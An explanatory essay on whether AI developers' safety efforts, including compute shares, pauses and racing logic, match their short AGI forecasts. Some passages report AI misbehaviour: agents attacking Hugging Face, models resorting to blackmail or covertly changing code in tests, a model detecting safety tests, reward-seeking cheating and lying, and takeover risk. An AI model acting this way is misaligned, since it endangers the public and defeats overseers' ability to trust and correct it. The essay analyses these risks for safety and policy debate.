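# What AI developers would have to do for their safety preparation to match their AGI forecasts

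## What developers forecast and what they admit is unsolved

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. All three have said publicly that AI able to match people at most intellectual work may be a few years away. Some of their current and recently departed safety staff also say that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. A company that accepts both statements seems to have unusual obligations, and former staff, outside researchers and lately some chief executives have argued over what those are.

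Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although each company defines the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable successors, which are then used in the same way.

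People at Anthropic use that last term differently. *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses it more loosely for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and by that definition it has already begun across the industry.

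### The stated timelines

OpenAI has named the most specific date. It aims to have an AI researcher, meaning a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a target for one kind of system and not quite a forecast of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could be an excellent AI researcher without meeting that definition, but the gap might not last long, since OpenAI could use the model to develop the missing abilities.

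Anthropic made its best-known dated forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The phrase, which Amodei prefers to "AGI," meant systems that would match or surpass Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. That is a higher bar than matching people at most intellectual work.

Anthropic's 2026 forecasts concern particular abilities, such as the length of task a model can reliably finish alone, measured by how long the task would take a person. Anthropic reports that its best model could finish tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to roughly four. If the trend holds, Anthropic expects that at some point in 2027 models could handle tasks that take a person weeks. It concedes that progress may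 level off, perhaps because more computing power and data will not produce research judgment, but it considers a stall unlikely.

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 is more urgent. He writes that AI has been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build AI. He also responds to a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He hopes that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which suggests he doesn't think those levels are decades away.

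Google DeepMind's clearest statement is from April 2025. Its safety researchers wrote in a technical paper that they were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that by 2030 developers would build AI that performs at the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

These forecasts describe different things, so an average of them would not be meaningful. One is an engineering target, another extrapolates a trend, and the DeepMind date marks a possibility its researchers would not rule out. All of them have a horizon of a few years, which is short compared with the time a safety discipline usually takes to mature.

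### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Forecasts from companies that sell AI invite suspicion, so outside measurement matters. The most thorough so far comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and model usage.

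For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026 and interviewed its employees. Their central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

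Much of the public evidence comes from a single index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

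The bottom of that interval is well above 1, so noise in the scores probably doesn't explain the speed-up. It is less clear whether the index measures the right thing. Infobae notes that METR warned the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

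METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that number. People still run the research and use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and the contrast with the 1.9 figure shows why. A person can write code many times faster while the company as a whole waits for experiments to finish.

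Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what is causing the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

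The finding surprised some close observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation, which assumes no bottleneck appears, puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and did not claim confidence.

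### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to produce still greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it need not wait for it to show up in its data.

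Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks, in the documents it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public:

- On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

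One day before the last statement, Anthropic wrote in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but it called this assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the later statement is about the direction of the company's research and does not rest on observations of current models.

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant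 researchers at both organizations still leaned toward "not crossed". The uncertainty is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

Anthropic's decision to count expectations is more informative than the exact date of crossing. Benchmarks measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will act late. But an expectation is only as reliable as the forecast behind it, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

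### The admissions that alignment is unsolved

In the same filings, Anthropic admitted that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic also warned that the speed-up could outpace its ability to develop, test and put in place safety measures.

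Two months earlier, on September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had been blunter when he announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end ...". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

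As Stanciuc (2026) reads him in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though not fake, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but felt bound to race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies on the pace of development more viable.

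Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger credited Anthropic for its efforts but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track" to have one.

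He then wrote that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic had said in its latest risk report. He was worried instead about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought".

These statements call for caution because the 10% is one person's judgment and Hubinger did not describe how AI would kill everyone. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, also suggested that companies might use such remarks as marketing before a stock market listing, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he said he was leaving the industry. It fits Hubinger only a little better, because few firms would choose to advertise that they have no plan for their product's main hazard.

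Developers can lack a plan for superintelligence and still do safety work. Anthropic has built automated tools that search its models for deception and other failures, and it tests the models in staged scenarios, as Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes. In some of those tests, frontier models have resorted to blackmail or covertly changed code. This research finds faults in models that people can still study and correct, whereas Hubinger was concerned about systems well beyond those models.

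### Earlier warnings from OpenAI

Three people who left OpenAI in 2024 had raised related concerns before the recent acceleration, and these concerns recur throughout the debate. Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. On leaving, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained partly about resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Steven Adler, who led safety research and programs, wrote when he announced his departure in January 2025 that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today". He added that the faster labs race, the less likely anyone is to find one in time. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) includes all three accounts.

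The fourth, Miles Brundage, was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness. Readiness here means having the safeguards, knowledge and procedures needed to build or use a given level of AI at an acceptable risk. When he resigned in October 2024, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world isn't ready either, Futurism reported. He also called AGI "an overloaded phrase" that suggests a sharper divide between before and after than he expected.

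In the same post, Brundage separated the question of being ready now from that of being on track to be ready when AGI arrives. Being unready today is not a failing in itself. A company that expects AGI in 2028 can consistently admit in 2026 that it is unprepared, provided that its preparations will be finished by 2028. Brundage left the second question more open than the first. Hubinger's reply two years later was that Anthropic has no plan yet and is not clearly on course to have one.

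Critics and some executives have proposed that a developer in this position devote more money, computing power and staff to safety, state in advance the conditions under which it will pause, and accept limits on the pace of development. They have also proposed that it publish a plan for reaching superintelligence safely, let outsiders verify its claims, and submit to enforcement.

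## How a forecast turns into a requirement

Brundage's distinction between being ready now and being on track to be ready amounts to comparing two dates. Let T be the date when a developer first has AI that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed. Let L be the date when the developer has safeguards good enough for that AI. Nobody knows either date, so a developer can only guess at a range for each. The important quantity is P(L > T), the probability that the safeguards arrive after the AI that needs them.

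The companies' public forecasts are mostly about T, while Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence was about L. Either kind of belief is harmless alone. A company that thinks alignment will take 30 years, for example, can take its time if superintelligence is 60 years away. The trouble comes from combining a short forecast for T with a long or very uncertain one for L:

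1. The developer believes that T may be only a few years away.
2. It also believes that L may be later than T, because some of the necessary science does not exist yet.
3. Together, these beliefs imply some probability that it will have dangerous AI without adequate safeguards.
4. If that probability is higher than the risk the developer says it accepts, it has to change its plans, its beliefs or its statement about acceptable risk.

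A developer can pass this test in two ways. Its own beliefs may imply that P(L > T) is no higher than the risk it accepts, or it may have a rule, which it will actually follow, that delays T until L has arrived. A developer with such a rule can be very pessimistic about alignment and still be consistent, because it will wait as long as it has to.

Reaching AGI unready would not always end in catastrophe, so a developer that states its accepted risk as a chance of catastrophe has to convert it into a chance of being unready. If it accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe and thinks that half of all unready arrivals would end in one, it can tolerate a 2% chance of being unready. This calculation ignores catastrophes that would happen despite good safeguards.

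### A worked example

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any developer's forecast. They assume that T and L are independent, meaning that knowing one date wouldn't help you predict the other.

| When dangerous AI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Chance that safeguards are ready by then | Chance of arriving then and unready | The same, if every arrival comes one step later |
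|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| 2028 | 30% | 25% | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 2029 | 20% | 45% | 11% | 6% |
| Later | 30% | 70% | 9% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | | 60.5% | 46.5% |

The fourth column multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance that safeguards are not ready. For 2027 that is 20% times 90%, or 18%. The column adds up to 60.5%, so this developer should expect to be unprepared, even though it gives itself a 70% chance of being ready eventually.

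The last column shows the effect of a one-year delay. AI that would have come in 2027 comes in 2028 instead, when the safeguards have a 25% chance of being ready, and so on down the table. Arrivals in the "later" row stay there. The chance that AI arrives before the safeguards are ready falls to 46.5%, a large improvement but still far above any risk a company would be likely to defend in public.

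More money, staff and computing power for safety research would make L earlier, while pauses and limits on pace would make T later. In this example, the two approaches have the same effect. If safety research reached each level of readiness one step sooner and T did not move, the total would again be 46.5%. A developer that refuses to slow down could therefore try to show that its safety spending lowers the total as much as slowing down would. Doing both would lower it to 35%. Published plans and outside verification don't directly change either date, but they let other people check the developer's estimates of both.

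No delay of a fixed length gets the total chance of arriving unready below 30% here, because there is a 30% chance that the safeguards are not ready even in the "later" period. If the developer instead waits until the safeguards are ready, and follows that rule perfectly, the chance of arriving unready is zero, but there is a 30% chance that it will still be waiting at the end of the periods the table covers.

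Such a rule depends on the developer being able to tell when it has reached L. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect safety tests around half the time. Good behavior in those tests is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and a developer could sincerely believe it had reached L when it hadn't.

The 60.5% figure also depends on the assumption that T and L are independent. AI that speeds up capabilities research may speed up safety research too, in which case an early T would tend to come with an early L and the true risk would be lower. But commercial pressure could bring T forward while drawing people and computing power away from safety, which would make the risk higher. It is unclear which effect is larger, though developers that hope to use AI for alignment research are counting on the first.

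### If a less careful rival would win

The example assumes a single developer, but several companies can build frontier AI, so the T that matters to everyone else is the earliest date on which any of them reaches AGI. A company that delays reaching AGI by a year lowers the world's risk only if it would otherwise have been first. If a less careful rival is close behind, the company may lose its influence without reducing the risk.

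People at Anthropic have relied on this argument. When the company dropped its promise to pause on its own in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The show notes to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026) quote Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, as saying in September that "You can't do safety from second place". Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed the company, since 2025, to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

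In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy differently. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

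The Race to the Top is supposed to bring L forward at every company, including those that care less about safety. This is a real benefit, and a company that left the field would lose part of it. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which brings T forward as well. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, which is hard to reconcile with Heck's remark.

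Whether racing is consistent depends on the size of these effects. Suppose a careful developer would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached superintelligence first, and a careless rival would have a 40% chance. If the careful developer quits, the rival wins and the risk is 40%. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 30%, so racing looks safer. But if competition rushes both companies enough to raise each one's risk by 10 percentage points, the risk is 40% whether the careful developer races or quits.

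Critics think the hurry is substantial. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it do so eventually: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. The case for racing depends on an estimate of how bad the rivals are, and a company has an obvious motive to think poorly of them. If every developer considers itself the careful one, they can all feel justified in racing.

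In his resignation posts, Coxon also objected that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The calculation above compares racing with quitting and leaves out an agreement under which everyone slows down. He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Some people still at the companies hold similar views. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same article describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone.

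In a more patient version of the racing argument, the careful developer scales up aggressively at first, builds a lead, and then uses that lead to work on safety when the danger is greatest. This is consistent in principle, since it amounts to a rule for holding T back at the right moment. But it works only if the lead is long enough and the company will actually give it up.

The limited evidence on both points is discouraging. Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of whom worked at frontier AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. He then asked how much of that lead the company would voluntarily give up to develop more safely. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were about three months and a third of that lead. A show of hands is a crude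 survey, but it suggests that well-placed people expect about one month of extra caution.

Automation may also make a company that pauses fall further behind. Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses for a month today loses about a month to its competitors. If a competitor has thousands of AI researchers working around the clock, the company could lose several months of progress in that month, and the gap would keep growing. A developer that plans to race now and slow down later is therefore planning to slow down when doing so would set it back further. But a three-month lead would also allow for much more research by then, some of which could go to safety.

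The strongest remaining form of the defense applies the test to *marginal* risk, meaning the danger a developer adds to a world in which others are building AI anyway. A developer may say that it accepts only a small marginal risk and can't control the absolute risk. Anthropic's policy allows for this distinction. Since version 3.0, it has listed what the company will do alone separately from what it would like every developer to have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic presents the second list as what the industry needs to keep things safe, so if the company does less than that, it is by its own account doing too little to make the world safe. It can still be consistent, but only as a participant in a race that it thinks is too dangerous. A company in that position has a strong reason to seek rules that also bind its rivals.

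### What a developer would do with more time

A delay helps only if L keeps getting closer in the meantime. If safety research needs experiments on models that do not exist yet, stopping model development also stops the research, and both dates move back together.

Amodei thinks this was the situation in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares researching their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time for alignment, interpretability (the science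 of what happens inside a model), more testing, and what he calls operational excellence.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard technique for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, would use the extra time partly to prepare for a later slowdown. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until developers and governments have the security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts". This answers the objection in a different way, because an extra year could make it possible to get a second one even if alignment research produced no breakthrough.

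That may matter because the science could go badly. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and he does not think anyone can yet rely on the available fixes. Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) also depends on how hard the problems are. He thinks that if they are difficult but Anthropic's methods can solve them, the company mainly needs to improve its operations, which "seems doable", but that if they are well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone.

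Amodei and the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, agree that extra time would be useful but disagree about how much is needed. Amodei believes the extra year or two he hopes for could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even with the help AI might give to safety research.

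In the worked example, pessimism about L makes a short delay less valuable and increases the need for a long one. Suppose the chances of being ready by the four dates were 2%, 4%, 6% and 30%, which is closer to the pessimists' view. The developer would then have an 88.2% chance of arriving unready, and a delay of one step would lower it only to 82.4%. That is a reduction of about 6 percentage points, compared with 14 under the original figures.

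Long delays could also let rival countries catch up. Lifland says the American lead over China is "nowhere near" long enough to cover the years required, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

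The group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, puts dates on a successful version of this. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarizes the schedule:

- In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people go on using the existing ones.
- From 2030 to 2035 an international consortium lets capabilities rise no higher than those of top human experts.
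- From 2035 to 2039 the cap stays in place while alignment research matures.
- From 2040, if researchers can verify that it is safe, development continues to superintelligence.

Plan A allows about 11 years between the pause and the first steps beyond the cap, several times what Amodei has asked for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin, and the schedule would fail without one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He has not published an estimate of L that would show why a year or two is about right. The AI Futures Project's "many years" is also a judgment that nobody can test in advance.

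### If the forecasts are too short

A developer could also restore consistency by concluding that T is later than it had forecast. This is legitimate, and some well-informed people think it is correct. The best recent statement of this view comes from Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026.

Erdil doubts that there will soon be a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes research so much more efficient that progress explodes without more chips or much new data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%,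 and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

Erdil's estimates are much less alarming than Kokotajlo's, but they still imply too much risk for the hypothetical developer with a 1% limit on catastrophe. If the 20% is split evenly between 2027 and 2028, and the example's original chances of being ready by those dates still hold, the chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready is 16.5%. That figure very generously assumes that the safeguards are certain to be ready for any later arrival. With Erdil's lower figure of 10%, the chance would be about 8%. Both results are well above the 2% that the developer could tolerate. Longer timelines make a short pause look less urgent, and Erdil considers it too early for one. Yet Patel reports that both debaters think the situation calls for a sensible plan, and that the difference between their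 probabilities is not huge.

Only a very confident sceptic can escape the requirement altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, offers a middling forecast from June 2026. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Even this forecast puts a quarter of the probability no later than the year after it was published. Alexander also expects a long gap between the arrival of such AI and its use in even half of those jobs, with only a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years. Slow adoption, a common reason for doubting short timelines, has less bearing on T because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it before many customers use it.

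Recent revisions have also tended toward earlier dates. A 2025 episode of Patel's podcast with Erdil and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, has a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which is well after 2040, although AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Erdil said that some predictions from 2023 had been too conservative, including those about mathematics. This suggests that a developer shouldn't adopt a later date just because it is convenient, though it doesn't prove that the current estimates are too long.

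Uncertainty about T affects which preparations make sense. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they were not certain the benefits of pacing outweighed its downsides. They favored measures that would not disadvantage more cautious companies and that would be cheap, or useful anyway, if automated AI research and its dangers proved unlikely. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A developer that followed both pieces of advice would build the ability to slow down before deciding whether to use it.

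A company that holds Erdil's view would also have to say so. The test uses the developer's own beliefs, so the developer can't give investors and governments one forecast and then give a longer one when critics ask about safety. Anthropic would find it especially difficult to revise its forecast, since it has told investors that it has met its threshold for accelerating research and its chief executive is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

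### Inconsistent or reckless

Consistency is a low standard because a reckless developer can meet it. The developer in the worked example could make its beliefs, plans and statements consistent just by announcing that a 60.5% chance of reaching AGI unprepared is acceptable.

Critics often accuse a company of inconsistency and recklessness at once, though the two charges need different evidence. Critics can show inconsistency by comparing a company's conduct with its own forecasts and limits, but to show recklessness they have to argue that the limits themselves are wrong, however sincerely the company holds them. Coxon was mostly alleging recklessness when he called entering the "endgame" of AI development "a hubristic gamble".

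Anthropic's position is hard to classify because its people disagree. Amodei says that with the right choices the risks can be "very small", and that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Both could be right if the industry as a whole is making the wrong choices, which the Race to the Top is roughly meant to correct. But Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible does not cover the more likely case, in which safe AI is possible but will not be ready in time.

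The estimates for an unrestrained race are higher still. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%, and that it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. A developer that shared this view and kept going at full speed could still claim to be consistent by pointing to its rivals. But it would be accepting the risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it, and better forecasts of T and L would not give it the right to do so.

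## Money, computing power and staff for safety work

More resources for safety work can bring forward L, the date of adequate safeguards, without delaying T, the arrival of dangerous AI, so they are easier for a company to promise than a pause. Such promises and demands are usually expressed as a percentage, but people calculate it differently. Some use safety's share of a research budget, some use its share of the computing power ("compute") used for research, and others use its share of all the company's compute. The same effort can look several times larger or smaller depending on the choice.

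### The one-third proposal and the Superalignment pledge

The best-known demand for safety funding dates from 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in the journal Science that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They based the fraction on a judgment about priorities and did not derive it from an estimate of how much research would make advanced AI safe.

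OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by then, it did not grow as OpenAI acquired more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 1.25% of its compute four years later.

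The team apparently never got that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute never came close to 20%. Leike, who left that month, also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI had not said publicly how it would count the 20% or when the team would receive it, so outsiders could not notice a shortfall until insiders described one.

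### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic published the most detailed current figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research during one week in July. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12%.

Anthropic got these numbers by labeling its computing jobs, on what Gan calls a best-effort basis. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that the company counted jobs that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. That makes the safety estimate conservative, perhaps by a lot. If another 10% of research compute went to such jobs, counting half of it as safety work would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%. Business Today's *Anthropic says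 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

Press accounts of the 12% differ. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But the 12% applies only to research done by AI, so it isn't an upper estimate for the whole company.

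Safety work gets less than 6% of Anthropic's total computing. Gan cites documents Anthropic filed before its share sale, which show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took exactly 73%, safety work would get about 4.4% of the total. This estimate is rough because it mixes one week of computing with six months of spending and ignores free users.

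OpenAI has disclosed less. One of its executives, Mark Chen, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety. Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. On that estimate, the shift would equal 10 to 20% of research compute if Chen meant 5 to 10% of all compute, and 5 to 10% if he meant research compute alone. Either way, the compute that moved is in addition to whatever safety teams had before.

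OpenAI has also said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, or 20 units for every 100 used by the monitored work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This resembles the old Superalignment pledge only in size. The monitoring may prevent an accident this year without helping researchers learn how to align superintelligence.

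| Measure | What counts as safety | What it is divided by | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third proposal, 2024 | Spending on safety and ethical use | AI research budget | At least 33% |
| Superalignment pledge, 2023 | Compute for one team | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | 20% |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | Compute for jobs that mainly serve safety | Compute for AI research | About 6% |
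| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | Compute for watching AI systems | Compute for the work being watched | About 20% |

The third that Bengio and colleagues asked for is a share of money, which also pays for salaries, and it covers ethical use as well as safety. A company could use 6% of its research compute for safety and spend a much larger share of its payroll on it. Anthropic's share of compute therefore doesn't show that it does less than a fifth of what they asked for.

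A rough bound is still possible. Suppose a company gives safety 6% of its research compute and, very generously, count all its other research spending as safety spending, including every salary. The company would still miss the one-third target if compute made up more than about 71% of its research budget. If compute made up half, safety would need about 61% of the non-compute spending to reach the target. Compute is the largest expense at AI companies, so Anthropic is probably well short of a third by any reasonable count, although its published figures aren't enough to calculate the gap.

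### Minimum shares of computing power

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Plan A, proposed that the US government could require every American frontier developer to devote minimum shares of its compute to certain uses. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version in which each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

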